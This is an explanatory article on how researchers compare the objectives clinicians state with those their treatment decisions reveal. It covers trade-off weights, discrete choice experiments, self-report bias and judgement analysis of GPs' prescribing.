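# Comparing what clinicians say they aim for with what their decisions reveal

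## What stated and revealed objectives are

Medical decisions often trade one harm against another. A drug that prevents strokes may cause bleeding, and an operation that could lengthen a life may make the months after it worse. A clinician's *stated objective* is what they say, when asked, they are trying to achieve, including how much weight they say each aim or each fact about the patient carries. Their *revealed objective* is inferred from their decisions. It is the set of priorities that would best explain those decisions, given assumptions about what the clinician knew and could do.

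Stated and revealed objectives often differ. A *mismatch* is any difference between them, and it counts as real only if it remains after checking for missing data, error and constraint. Economists have long made the same distinction between what people say they prefer and what they choose. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies the distinction to language models, gives the usual account that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers, while revealed preferences emerge in behaviour under constraints and trade-offs. A clinician's conduct also reflects things other than their objective, so it isn't necessarily a truer guide to that objective than what they say.

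### An invented example: strokes and bleeds

The doctor, patients and numbers in this example are fictional. People with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, are prone to blood clots that can travel to the brain and cause a stroke. A blood thinner prevents some of these strokes but causes some serious bleeds. Suppose a doctor says that a serious bleed is as bad as a stroke. This statement implies a *trade-off weight*, which is how much of one outcome a person will give up to avoid another. Here it is the number of prevented strokes needed to make up for one serious bleed, so the doctor's stated weight is 1.

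A doctor is deciding whether to prescribe a drug to two patients. For every 100 people like patient A, the drug would prevent 3 strokes and cause 2 serious bleeds, and the doctor does not prescribe it. For every 100 people like patient B, it would prevent 5 strokes and cause the same number of serious bleeds, and the doctor prescribes it.

Call the weight behind these decisions *w*. The drug is worth giving when the strokes it prevents outnumber the bleeds it causes multiplied by *w*. So the two decisions imply:

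- Refusing patient A makes sense only if 3 ≤ 2*w*, so *w* is at least 1.5.
- Treating patient B makes sense only if 5 ≥ 2*w*, so *w* is at most 2.5.

The revealed weight is therefore between 1.5 and 2.5, which excludes the stated weight of 1. A doctor who applied a weight of 1 would have prescribed for patient A, because preventing three strokes would outweigh causing two bleeds.

The decisions only place the weight between 1.5 and 2.5. A third patient, for whom the drug would prevent 4 strokes and cause 2 bleeds, would cut that range in half: prescribing would put the weight between 1.5 and 2, and not prescribing would put it between 2 and 2.5. If patient B's prescription were the only decision on file, any weight up to 2.5 would fit, including the stated one, and there would be no mismatch to explain. The economists Manski and Mullahy (2025) explain in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation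 of Social Welfare?* that even when a rational person knows exactly what each option will bring, one choice shows only that the person likes the chosen option at least as much as the others on offer. It does not show how the person ranks everything else.

### Four things that are easily confused

"What the doctor is trying to do" can mean at least four things. The first is the objective the doctor states, which in the example is a weight of 1. The second is the objective the doctor's decisions imply, which is a weight between 1.5 and 2.5.

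The doctor's original statement and decisions don't determine which objective the doctor would endorse on reflection. After seeing the two decisions side by side, along with the arithmetic, the doctor might say that a bleed is worse after all, because the prescription causes it, and revise the stated weight to 2. Or the doctor might decide that refusing patient A was a mistake.

Finally, the weight that would serve the patient may be different. Patient A may have watched a parent live for years with the effects of a stroke, and may be willing to accept two bleeds to avoid one stroke. A bleed then has a weight of 0.5 relative to a stroke, lower than any weight the doctor has stated or revealed through decisions.

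Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, make a similar distinction for consumers between revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's actions, and normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They treat self-reports as one source of evidence about those interests, and "informed preferences", the choices people make after real training or education, as another. Their examples come mostly from retirement saving, where people choose for themselves. In medicine, the person choosing is usually not the person whose interests count, so a doctor can act exactly on a considered view and still fail a patient who sees the matter differently.

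Evidence on saving shows that people's behavior can differ greatly from what they would say they prefer. At one company, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to raise their contributions within two months, and almost none did. At four other firms, when employees had to sign up for the pension plan, between 25% and 43% were in it six months after being hired. When the firm enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were. If these choices reflected a settled view about saving, the default should hardly have mattered. Similarly, a doctor's prescriptions may not reflect a settled view about treatment if the electronic order form has a box already ticked.

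One person's choices can even contradict each other. Beshears and colleagues give the case of someone who counts anything that is not immediate at half its value, and who can take a loss of 4 now for a gain of 6 one period later. Well in advance, both count half, so the total is −2 + 3 = 1 and the person plans to go ahead. When the moment comes, the loss counts in full, so the total is −4 + 3 = −1 and the person backs out. A doctor who resolves on Monday to raise a hard subject with a patient on Friday, and on Friday puts it off, may fit this pattern. The two choices reveal different priorities, and we can't tell from the conduct alone which are the doctor's own.

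### Why conduct alone does not show the objective

A clinician's decision depends on four things. The *objective* is the outcomes the clinician cares about and the weight given to each. *Beliefs* are what the clinician expects to happen under each option. *Constraints* are the limits on which options are available, set by what the hospital stocks, what the rules allow and what the patient will accept. *Skill* is how well the clinician reads the case and turns the other three into a decision. The calculation that gave 1.5 to 2.5 varied only the objective. It assumed that the doctor expected the same numbers of strokes and bleeds as the analyst, made no mistakes and was free to choose.

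If we relax the assumption about beliefs, we can let *b* be the number of bleeds per 100 patients that the doctor expects, the same for both patients, and keep the stroke figures unchanged. Withholding the drug from patient A now implies that *w* × *b* is at least 3, and giving it to patient B implies that it is at most 5. The decisions limit only this product, not *w* or *b* separately. If the doctor expects 2 bleeds, the weight lies between 1.5 and 2.5, as before. If the doctor expects 4, it lies between 0.75 and 1.25, which fits the stated weight of 1. A doctor who stated that weight sincerely but believed the drug to be twice as dangerous as it is would leave the same record as one who secretly dreaded bleeds. The first needs better information about risk, whereas a conversation with the second would have to be about values.

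Constraints can invalidate the inference. If patient A turned the drug down, or lived too far from any clinic that could do the required blood tests, the doctor had no choice about treatment and the lower limit of 1.5 disappears. Only patient B's upper limit of 2.5 remains, which is compatible with a weight of 1. The lower limit also disappears if the doctor misread patient A's heart tracing and missed the irregular rhythm, because the decision not to treat then reflects that mistake rather than the weight the doctor gives to bleeds. The doctor may also have known something about patient A, such as a recent fall, that nobody wrote down.

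This problem is general. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics. One player, the proposer, offers to split a sum of money. The other either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski imagines proposers with one of two objectives and one of three beliefs about how responders will behave, and works out what each would offer. With $100 to divide, the results are:

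| What the proposer believes about acceptance | Offer if the proposer cares only about their own money | Offer if the proposer cares equally about both players' money |
|---|---|---|
| The chance rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for $50 | $25 | $50 |
| The chance rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for $50 | $50 | $50 |
| The chance rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for $100 | $50 | about $67 |

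Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four are purely selfish. An observer who sees a $50 offer cannot tell whether the proposer is fair-minded or is selfish and expects low offers to be rejected.

Economists usually avoid this difficulty by assuming that people's expectations are objectively correct, which leaves only their preferences to infer. Manski thinks this assumption is often "implausible in the extreme", because people estimating the odds face the same shortage of data as the economists who study them. In earlier work on students' decisions about schooling, Manski showed that a researcher who misjudges how young people use information about their own ability may conclude that they do not care how education will affect their earnings, when in fact they do. An analyst of medical records could similarly report that a doctor is indifferent to strokes when the doctor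 merely doubts that the drug prevents them. Manski proposes asking people for their expectations, as probabilities, and combining the answers with the record of what they chose.

### Where the ideas come from

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced what became known as revealed preference in a 1938 article in *Economica*. Economists at the time explained demand by utility, which originally meant the amount of satisfaction a consumer felt. Samuelson objected that once economists had stopped believing in utility as a psychological fact, using it to explain behaviour was circular, because people were said to buy what gave them utility, and the evidence for the utility was that they bought it. He proposed starting from choices instead and requiring them to be consistent. According to Hands in *The Road to Rationalization*, the core idea is that someone who chooses A when B is available should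 choose B only when A is not available.

Historians disagree about how radical Samuelson meant this to be. According to Hands, the theory's original purpose was to take mental states out of the study of consumer choice entirely. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, says the familiar picture of a young Samuelson bent on abolishing utility is misleading. Moscati argues that from about mid-1938 Samuelson favoured a theory that kept utility but used it only to rank options. Philosophers have since taken up the dispute over whether choices should define what a person wants or only serve as evidence of it.

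Samuelson's scheme requires a record of one person's repeated choices as prices and income change. Manski calls it "more a thought experiment than a practical proposal", since researchers rarely have such data. Clinical records come closer than most data, because a single doctor may make hundreds of decisions about the same drug for patients with different balances of benefit and harm. Patients A and B are like two different price lists in Samuelson's scheme. The analogy is loose, because real patients differ in far more than their risks.

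Chris Argyris and Donald Schön drew a related distinction in their 1974 book *Theory in Practice*, after being asked to help prepare educational administrators to reform schools. In the preface, which Gall quotes, they suggest that people may struggle to learn new theories of action because they already have theories that determine what they do. They called these existing theories "theories-in-use". An "espoused theory" is the one a person gives when asked how they would act, and it serves to describe and justify behaviour. *Chris Argyris*, a profile on the education website infed, gives the example of someone who rushes out of the office citing a "crisis" with a client, but is really leaving because the paperwork had become boring.

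According to *Resource papers in action research*, Argyris and Schön distinguished two theories, one consistent with what a person says and another consistent with what the person does, though people often reduce this to a gap between words and deeds. The second theory is mostly tacit, and they compared it to the grammar that speakers follow without being able to recite it. On this account, a doctor whose stated weight for an objective differs from the weight their decisions reveal is not necessarily lying or careless.

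A theory-in-use is broader than a revealed objective, however. It includes assumptions about oneself, other people and the surroundings, so it combines the goals and beliefs that the stroke example had to separate. Argyris reported that nearly everyone in the studies behind the idea acted on a theory-in-use built around winning and keeping control, while most people espoused openness and shared decisions. But the infed profile notes that Argyris and close associates did the great majority of that research themselves, so the evidence is narrower than the idea's fame suggests.

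### Why it matters for systems trained on clinical records

A computer system trained to predict the invented doctor's decisions will learn to withhold the drug from patients like A. Giving the drug to 1,000 such patients would prevent 30 strokes and cause 20 serious bleeds, so by the doctor's stated weight, withholding it does harm equivalent to 10 extra strokes. If the doctor refused because of an exaggerated fear of bleeding, the system will reproduce a factual error. If the reason was the distance to the nearest clinic, the system may go on refusing in a city hospital with its own laboratory. Training the system on the stated weight avoids both faults, but the doctor may have said "exactly as bad" because it was a round answer to an awkward question, and the refusals may rest on sound experience that the doctor never put into words.

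Hiding the treatment is one way to separate clinicians' values from their beliefs about treatment. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare two sets of outcomes without learning which treatment produced either. They see only the facts about the patient that ought to affect the trade-off. In the paper's example of Parkinson's disease, these include age, because tolerance for a side effect legitimately changes with age. They exclude ethnicity, which may help predict how well a treatment works but should not affect whether tremor is judged better than cognitive impairment. The method then estimates the probability that clinicians prefer one set of outcomes to the other for that kind of patient. A probability of 70% could mean that seven in ten clinicians firmly prefer it, or that each clinician leans towards it without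 being sure.

Answers of this kind have the same strengths and weaknesses as other statements. Observed choices have the advantage of being real, but Manski and Mullahy expect more from research on stated choices, because a survey can pose choices that everyday life never offers. They caution that respondents often get less information than they would have when facing the real decision.

To compare stated and revealed objectives properly, researchers need data on both from the same people, which they seldom have. According to *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), researchers typically collect stated and revealed preferences in separate data sets, often by design, with no way to match individuals. Suppose a survey of doctors yields a weight of 1 and a hospital's records yield a weight of 2. The weights may differ only because the doctors who answered the survey were not the ones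 who wrote the prescriptions.

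## Recording what clinicians say they are trying to achieve

Researchers obtain a stated objective in five main ways. They interview clinicians, ask them to rate the importance of each aim, present written cases (vignettes), run discrete choice experiments, or look for existing statements in patients' notes and clinical guidelines. The table shows what each method might produce for the invented doctor deciding about a blood thinner.

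| Method | Example | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | "What worried you when you decided against the drug?" | Aims and reasons in the doctor's own words |
| Direct rating | "Divide 100 points between preventing strokes and avoiding bleeds." | A number for each aim |
| Vignette | "Would you prescribe for this 78-year-old, who fell last month?" | A decision about a described patient |
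| Discrete choice experiment | "Per 100 patients, drug X prevents 5 strokes and causes 3 bleeds. Drug Y prevents 3 and causes 1. Which would you prescribe?" | A set of choices that imply a trade-off weight |
| Existing text | "Aim: avoid another bleed", written in the notes | An aim that someone wrote down for another purpose |

Interviews are most useful when researchers don't yet know which aims matter, because clinicians can raise things that nobody thought to ask about. *Understanding general practitioners’ prescribing choices to patients with chronic low back pain* (Hamilton, Lin and colleagues, 2023) notes that GPs interviewed about painkillers have described feeling obliged to help their patients. But an interview seldom shows how much weight a clinician gives each aim, since a doctor who says "I try to balance the risks" could be giving each risk any weight.

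Researchers often interview people before running a survey. *Physician admission preferences under the Diagnosis-Intervention Packet payment system*, which concerns a payment reform in China, took the considerations for its choice experiment from 16 national policy documents and interviews with three senior clinicians and five hospital administrators. A list drawn up this way may lean towards what managers think doctors consider.

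Clinicians may also be unwilling to admit some motives, or unaware of them. In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019) asked American doctors whether they had at least sometimes intervened for non-clinical reasons in the past year. Of those surveyed, 54% said they had done so because of patients' expectations and 39% because they feared malpractice claims, but only 9% because of their practice's finances. Yet the same paper cites several studies in which doctors changed their treatment substantially when payments changed. The other 91% may still have answered honestly, since a payment rule can shape a doctor's habits without the doctor considering money in any one decision.

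Numerical ratings are hard to turn into a trade-off. If the doctor gives 60 points to strokes and 40 to bleeds, we can't tell how many prevented strokes would make up for one bleed. The doctor may have been comparing one stroke with one bleed, or all the strokes the drug prevents with all the bleeds it causes. (The next section compares GPs' ratings with their decisions about cholesterol.) The question also has to make clear whose priorities it concerns. Mühlbacher, Stoll and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy*, asked German doctors what they thought patients prefer. A doctor's answer to that question is a belief about patients, which could differ from the doctor's own aims.

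With vignettes, every doctor considers the same patient, so differences between their answers can't come from differences between patients. But the answer is a decision, and like a real prescription, it doesn't show why the doctor made it.

Existing documents have the advantage that nobody wrote them to please a researcher. But clinicians may write notes with a colleague, an insurer or a court in mind, and a guideline gives the profession's aims, which an individual doctor may not share. Guidelines at the time of Cutler and colleagues' survey advised against implanting a defibrillator in patients whose heart failure caused symptoms even at rest. Yet 62% of the cardiologists surveyed said they would recommend one for such a patient most of the time or almost always, so the guidelines did not accurately reflect the objectives of most of these doctors.

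### How a choice experiment yields a trade-off weight

According to *The evolving landscape of discrete choice experiments in health* (2025), these experiments are the most common way to quantify the preferences of patients, the public and health professionals. Researchers describe each option by a few attributes, such as strokes prevented and bleeds caused, and vary the levels of those attributes between questions. They then fit a model that scores each option as a weighted sum of its attributes. The probability of choosing an option rises with its score.

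Suppose the invented doctor answers a dozen such questions and the fitted score for prescribing is

*V* = 0.4 × (strokes prevented per 100 patients) − 0.6 × (bleeds caused per 100 patients).

Prescribing has a score of *V*, and not prescribing has a score of 0. In the standard model, called a logit, the probability of prescribing is exp(*V*) / (exp(*V*) + 1). For patient A, with 3 strokes prevented and 2 bleeds caused, *V* is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, so the probability is 50%. For patient B, with 5 strokes prevented and 2 bleeds caused, *V* is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the probability is 69%.

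One more bleed lowers the score by 0.6, and preventing 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 more strokes restores it. The trade-off weight is therefore 1.5, on the same scale as the weights in the earlier example.

The ratio is more informative than either coefficient alone. If both coefficients were twice as large, the probability for patient B would rise to 83%, but the ratio would still be 1.5. Larger coefficients can mean only that a person answers more consistently, so comparing raw coefficients between groups is risky.

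Many models also include a constant for a general leaning towards or against prescribing. With a constant of −0.8, the probability falls to 31% for patient A and 50% for patient B, and the weight does not change. An analyst who left the constant out would mistake this general reluctance to prescribe for extra concern about bleeding.

*Is There Any Difference in Preferences Between Patients and Physicians?* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used ratios of this kind to compare 168 Chinese doctors with 1,784 patients, all of whom chose between diabetes drugs. The doctors' coefficients were 0.94 for a drug that protects the heart and −0.11 for each extra 100 yuan a month, so they valued the protection at roughly 850 yuan a month (the paper gives 864, about $121). The paper gives 277 yuan for patients, although its printed coefficients, 0.84 and −0.40, imply 210. With either figure, most of the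 gap comes from how strongly each group reacted to cost relative to the benefit.

The meaning of the doctors' 864 yuan is less clear. Xiang and colleagues describe it in one place as doctors' estimate of what patients would be willing to pay, and in another as what doctors believe is reasonable for patients to pay. Only the second description resembles a stated objective, since the first is a belief about patients.

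The paper also ranks the attributes by "relative importance", and cost comes first for patients at 31.6%. This percentage depends on the survey's price range, which was 0 to 600 yuan. With the same coefficients and a top price of 200 yuan, cost would have accounted for about 13%, less than the drug's effect on blood sugar. This kind of ranking is therefore an unstable measure of what people value, whereas the exchange rate between yuan and heart protection would be the same with either top price.

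### A choice experiment with GPs

Hamilton and colleagues asked 210 Australian GPs to make 12 treatment choices each in November 2021. Every question described a patient who had had low back pain for three months and rated it 6 out of 10. The patient in the published example is Jamie, aged 49, who has already tried paracetamol and ibuprofen with little relief. The GP could choose an opioid, a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (the class that includes ibuprofen) or neither. Between questions, the researchers varied the particular drug, the amount of pain relief and how many patients in ten would have mild side effects. They also varied whether the pain spread to the leg and whether the patient had gastric reflux, cardiovascular risk or depression.

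The modelled probability of choosing an NSAID was 45.2%, and of choosing an opioid 28.8%. GPs were more likely to prescribe a drug that relieved more pain (a coefficient of 0.116 per point) and less likely to prescribe one with more side effects (−0.142 per unit). Hamilton and colleagues do not report a trade-off weight, but these coefficients imply one. If a unit of side effects is one more affected patient in ten, GPs wanted about 1.2 more points of pain relief to accept it. This estimate is very imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the pain coefficient runs from 0.017 to 0.215. Even if we treat the side-effect coefficient as exact, the weight could be anything from about 0.7 to more than 8.

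Pain relief, side effects and the patient's other conditions did not significantly alter the choice between an opioid and an NSAID. The result for other conditions is surprising because earlier research suggests that GPs hesitate to give NSAIDs to patients with stomach problems and avoid opioids in patients with depression. The reported analysis uses the number of conditions, so opposite effects may have cancelled out. Some of the apparent preference for NSAIDs may also be a preference for fewer side effects, since the opioid option came with side effects in 7 or 4 out of 10 patients and the NSAID option in 4 or 2.

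The GPs were 34 years old on average, with 6.5 years in practice, so they were younger and less experienced than Australian GPs generally. Hamilton and colleagues note that younger GPs are more likely to follow guidelines. They also caution that they measured only stated choices, not what the GPs actually do. The patients on screen couldn't ask for stronger pain relief, but Hamilton and colleagues suggest that pressure to satisfy patients who expect relief may influence real prescribing.

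### Vignette answers and regional spending

Cutler and colleagues compared what doctors say they would do with records of actual care, but only region by region. They mailed vignettes to American cardiologists and primary care doctors. Two described patients aged 75 and 85 with very severe heart failure, who were already taking as much medication as could help them. Up to half of such patients die within a year. The doctors indicated how often they would recommend various treatments, including a pacemaker or intensive care, and how often they would discuss palliative care, which aims at comfort.

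The researchers labelled doctors "cowboys" if, most of the time, they would recommend at least one intensive treatment beyond what guidelines supported for both patients. "Comforters" were doctors who would discuss palliative care with both patients most of the time. Primary care doctors saw only the older patient's case, so their labels were based on that case alone. About a quarter of the doctors were cowboys and 37% were comforters.

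Across 74 regions, the shares of cowboys and comforters accounted for 36% of the variation in end-of-life spending by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Adding how often doctors said they would schedule routine follow-up visits raised this to over 60%. Patients' preferences, taken from a separate survey, alone accounted for only 20%.

Cutler and colleagues also associate 35% of end-of-life spending with doctors' beliefs that are unsupported by clinical evidence. They reached this figure by using their model to estimate how far spending would fall in these regions if there were no cowboys, every doctor were a comforter and all of them followed the guidelines on follow-up. They acknowledge that the calculation is conjectural.

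None of this shows that individual doctors do as they say. The researchers did not have permission to match doctors' answers to their own billing records, so they compared regional averages, often based on a handful of doctors in each region. An association between averages can hide the opposite pattern among individuals. In this invented example each region has ten doctors with equal numbers of patients:

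| Region | Doctors who say they would intervene | Their spending per patient | Other doctors | Their spending per patient | Regional average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | $36,000 | 8 | $41,000 | $40,000 |
| South | 6 | $58,000 | 4 | $63,000 | $60,000 |

The South has more doctors who say they would intervene, and it spends more. But within each region, those doctors spend less than their colleagues. Something else about the South, such as a larger supply of intensive-care beds, could be raising everyone's spending and also making intervention seem normal to the doctors surveyed. Cutler and colleagues cite research in which cardiologists who moved to another region changed their practice towards the local norm. They also cite a study of patients who moved, in which the share of cowboy cardiologists helped to explain differences in spending. That is evidence against the idea that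 spending differs only because some regions have sicker people, but it still describes regions rather than individual doctors.

The vignette answers are also difficult to treat as stated objectives. Cutler and colleagues assume that the answers are "all in", meaning that they already reflect the financial and organisational pressures on the doctor as well as clinical beliefs. If so, an answer is closer to a forecast of behaviour than to a statement of aims. They attribute whatever the measured pressures do not explain to beliefs about treatment, but a doctor who overrates pacemakers and a doctor who thinks any chance of a longer life is worth taking might give the same answer.

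### What doctors report about their own practice

Comparisons of doctors' reports with records are less encouraging. Adams, Soumerai and colleagues (1999), in *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines*, found 326 studies of whether clinicians follow guidelines. Only ten measured the same practices through both self-reports and a more objective source, such as medical records, prescriptions or visits by actors posing as patients. Clinicians overstated their adherence in 87% of 37 comparisons. The median overstatement was 27 percentage points, so a typical group that claimed to follow a recommendation 80% of the time might have followed it about 53%.

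Adams and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that clinicians give the answer that reflects well on them. In two of the five comparisons without overstatement, the GPs apparently did not know the guideline, so they did not know which answer would reflect well on them. Clinicians might also remember an action as more recent than it was. Records contain errors too, since a doctor may examine a patient and not write it down, but Adams and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large and consistent gap.

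These findings are compatible with those of Cutler and colleagues. If three doctors claim adherence of 90%, 80% and 70%, and the true figures are 63%, 53% and 43%, their claims rank them correctly but are all 27 points too high. Statements can therefore help to predict who will do more of something while being a poor guide to how much they do, which is the information needed to compare trade-off weights.

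Clinicians who overstate their adherence to a guideline may still be sincere about their objective. A doctor who says "I prescribe this to 80% of eligible patients" is making a claim about conduct, and can get it wrong while sincerely aiming for 100%. When the studies asked clinicians why they had not followed a guideline, some mentioned missing equipment or inadequate skills, which are constraints rather than objectives.

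### How well choice experiments predict real choices

In *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018) define *hypothetical bias* as the difference between the preferences people show in these experiments and those they show in reality. It can arise because the questions leave out things that matter in real life, because people have not settled what they want, or because they stand to gain by exaggerating.

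A pooled analysis of six studies compared the experiments' predictions with what people later did. The experiments correctly predicted the choices of 88% of those who accepted a test, vaccine or treatment, but only 34% of those who declined. Overall, they were right about 75% of the 844 people. Predicting that everyone would accept would have done just as well, because 76% did, so the 88% is less impressive than it looks.

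Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025) updated the review in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*. They pooled ten studies and estimated the two figures at 89% and 52%. The improvement in predicting refusals depends heavily on three studies that share an author. Without those studies, the figures are 85% and 39%.

Some of the errors follow a pattern familiar from self-reports. In one Dutch study, a model built from patients' answers predicted that 58.5% of those with breast cancer would choose a hospital known for high-quality care. Only 21.7% did, and most went to nearby hospitals. Doctors may similarly give more weight to long-term outcomes in a survey than late in a busy clinic, but neither review has the data to test this.

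Only one study in the two reviews concerned professionals. Its participants were members of a committee that appraises new medicines for Wales, and the models correctly predicted 64% of the committee's decisions. Zhang and colleagues also found that no study had checked the trade-offs themselves against real choices. We therefore have some evidence, mostly for patients, about whether people will do what a choice experiment predicts, but almost none about whether a clinician's stated weight of 1.5 resembles the weight behind their prescriptions.

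### Eliciting a statement that can be compared with decisions

A researcher who wants to make that comparison should ask about the same cases that appear in the records. For the invented doctor, this means describing patients with the ages, stroke risks and bleeding histories of people the doctor treats. The researcher should also link the answers to that doctor's own decisions, not to regional averages. For *Clinician Awareness of Adherence to Hypertension Guidelines*, researchers asked 139 clinicians at three American veterans' medical centres about their own adherence, then extracted six months of data on those clinicians' patients.

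Outcomes must also be defined the same way in the survey and in the hospital's data. A doctor answering a survey may take "serious bleed" to mean a brain haemorrhage, while the hospital's database counts every bleed that led to a transfusion. *A reporting checklist for discrete choice experiments in health* recommends showing each attribute in the wording that respondents saw, which lets readers spot such differences.

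Even with matching definitions, a doctor who expects more bleeds than the survey states will appear to apply different weights in the survey and in the clinic, because only the survey supplies the risks. The researcher should also ask what the doctor expects for each case, as Manski proposed.

Both weights should be on the same scale, such as prevented strokes per serious bleed, each with a margin of error. The two models should treat a general reluctance to prescribe in the same way, for the reason given above. Statistical methods for pooling stated and actual choices, covered in a later section, also need a common scale.

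The researcher should record the statement before anyone estimates the revealed weight. A doctor who has seen the result may adjust the statement to match it, and an analyst who knows the statement may favor a model that fits it. The survey can also change later decisions. In a study of chlamydia screening, people completed a choice experiment before a doctor offered them the test, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the experiment's questions helped them decide. It is safer to use decisions the doctor made before the survey, and to hide them while the doctor answers. The researcher should also write down in advance how large a difference will count as a mismatch. If the margin of error is as wide as in the back-pain experiment, a stated weight of 1 could still match a revealed weight estimated at 5.

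## Estimating a clinician's priorities from a set of cases

The most direct way to compare a stated objective with a revealed one is to show a doctor a long series of patients, record a decision on each, and use regression to estimate how much each fact about the patient influenced the decisions. The doctor then says how much weight they gave each fact. Psychologists call these facts *cues* and the weights estimated by regression the doctor's *tacit policy*. The method is called "judgement analysis" or "policy capturing".

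### From decisions to weights

Suppose the doctor rates, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to prescribe a drug for each patient. With 13 cues, the regression equation is

*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*X*₁ + *b*₂*X*₂ + … + *b*₁₃*X*₁₃ + *e*

Here *Y* is the rating, each *X* is the value of a cue, and *e* is the part of the rating that the cues do not explain. The analyst chooses the values of *b* that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

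These coefficients are in different units, such as rating points per unit of cholesterol or per year of age, so analysts usually standardise them. A standardised weight of 0.38 for cholesterol means that when cholesterol rises by one standard deviation, the rating rises by 0.38 standard deviations. Suppose a doctor's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the patients' cholesterol levels are spread evenly from 6.5 to 8.0 mmol/l. A patient at the top of that range then gets a rating about 25 points higher than an otherwise identical patient at the bottom. Over a narrower range, cholesterol would make less difference to the ratings and its weight would be smaller, even if the doctor's thinking were the same. The "relative importance" percentages in the diabetes survey also depended on the range of values in this way.

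Correlated cues make the weights hard to separate. If most of the diabetic patients in the series are also overweight, a doctor who responds only to diabetes and one who responds only to weight will give nearly the same ratings. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) describes an experiment in which judges seemed to use at most three cues when the cues were correlated, but nine to eleven when they were not.

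Researchers often generate imaginary patients at random to keep the correlations between cues low, but this makes the patients less realistic. It can also exaggerate disagreement between doctors, because two doctors who rely on different cues will treat most real patients alike if those cues usually occur together. Using realistic patients requires many more cases, and *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, warns that boredom may then change how participants judge.

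The number of cases determines how small a weight the analyst can detect. With uncorrelated cues, the standard error of a standardised weight is roughly

√((1 − *R*²) / (*n* − *k* − 1))

where *n* is the number of cases, *k* is the number of cues and *R*² is the share of the variation in ratings that the regression explains. With 130 cases, 13 cues and an *R*² of 0.42, the standard error is about 0.07. Only weights beyond about 0.14 in either direction would then pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. Halving that threshold would take about 480 cases.

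Estimating a doctor's priorities takes fewer cases when the doctor's judgements are more predictable. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, a study of Irish GPs and back pain, the average *R*² for judgements of severity was 0.78. With that fit, about 60 cases would be enough to estimate 13 weights as precisely as 130 cases do when *R*² is 0.42.

### Thirty-five GPs and a cholesterol drug

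Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, applied the method to prescribing cholesterol-lowering drugs. They recruited 35 GPs in and around Plymouth, England, about a quarter of those they wrote to. Each GP used a computer to view the same 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 cues, and clicked on a line from 0% to 100% to show how likely they would be to prescribe. The GPs were to assume that each patient had already had the usual advice on diet and smoking, and that referral to a consultant was not an option. The correlation between any two cues was below 0.20.

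Immediately afterwards, a researcher went through the cues with the doctor. For each one, the doctor said which end of its range would make them more likely to prescribe, and rated from 0 to 10 how much it affected their decisions. The table shows the results for nine of the cues, based on usable interviews from 34 doctors and usable decisions from 33. A minus sign means the cue made prescribing less likely.

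| Cue | Doctors who said it raised / lowered their likelihood of prescribing (of 34) | Doctors whose decisions it significantly raised / lowered (of 33) | Median rating | Mean regression weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 / 0 | 31 / 0 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 27 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Diabetes | 28 / 3 | 20 / 2 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 6 | 0.09 |
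| Family history of heart disease | 31 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 7 | 0.06 |
| High blood pressure | 27 / 5 | 7 / 1 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Being overweight | 5 / 21 | 0 / 8 | −3.5 | −0.07 |
| Smoking | 11 / 19 | 3 / 11 | −3.5 | −0.09 |
| Personality | 7 / 7 | 2 / 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Of 34 doctors, 31 said that a family history of heart disease made them more likely to prescribe, but in their decisions on the cases, it significantly raised the likelihood of prescribing for only 7 of 33. The doctors gave both family history and diabetes a median rating of 7 out of 10. Yet diabetes significantly raised the likelihood of prescribing for 20 doctors, and its average weight was two and a half times that of family history.

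When Evans and colleagues plotted every rating against the matching regression weight, the points formed a triangle. Cues that a doctor rated near zero usually had weights near zero, but cues rated highly had weights ranging from negligible to large. Doctors were therefore usually right when they said they ignored a cue, but much less reliable when they said they used one. Harries, whose thesis covers the same GPs, reports that on average only about four cues had a significant influence on a doctor's decisions. Doctors who took longer over the cases did not use significantly more cues.

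The doctors also agreed with each other more in what they said than in what they did. Harries measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, and the doctors' actual ratings of the patients scored 0.25. Some of that disagreement came from inconsistency in the doctors' ratings. Using the ratings predicted by each doctor's regression weights removes this inconsistency and raises the score to 0.46. The ratings predicted from the doctors' stated weights scored 0.62.

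The doctors disagreed about whether to treat smokers, even though smoking clearly increases the risk of heart disease. In the interviews, 19 said they were less likely to treat a smoker and 11 said more likely. Some of the 19 thought smoking was so much more dangerous than high cholesterol that the drug would be a waste of money and effort. Others withheld the drug to pressure the patient to stop smoking. Another common view amounted to "why help someone who is unwilling to help themselves?" A belief about the drug's benefit, a tactic for improving the patient's health and a moral judgement can therefore all produce the same negative weight for smoking.

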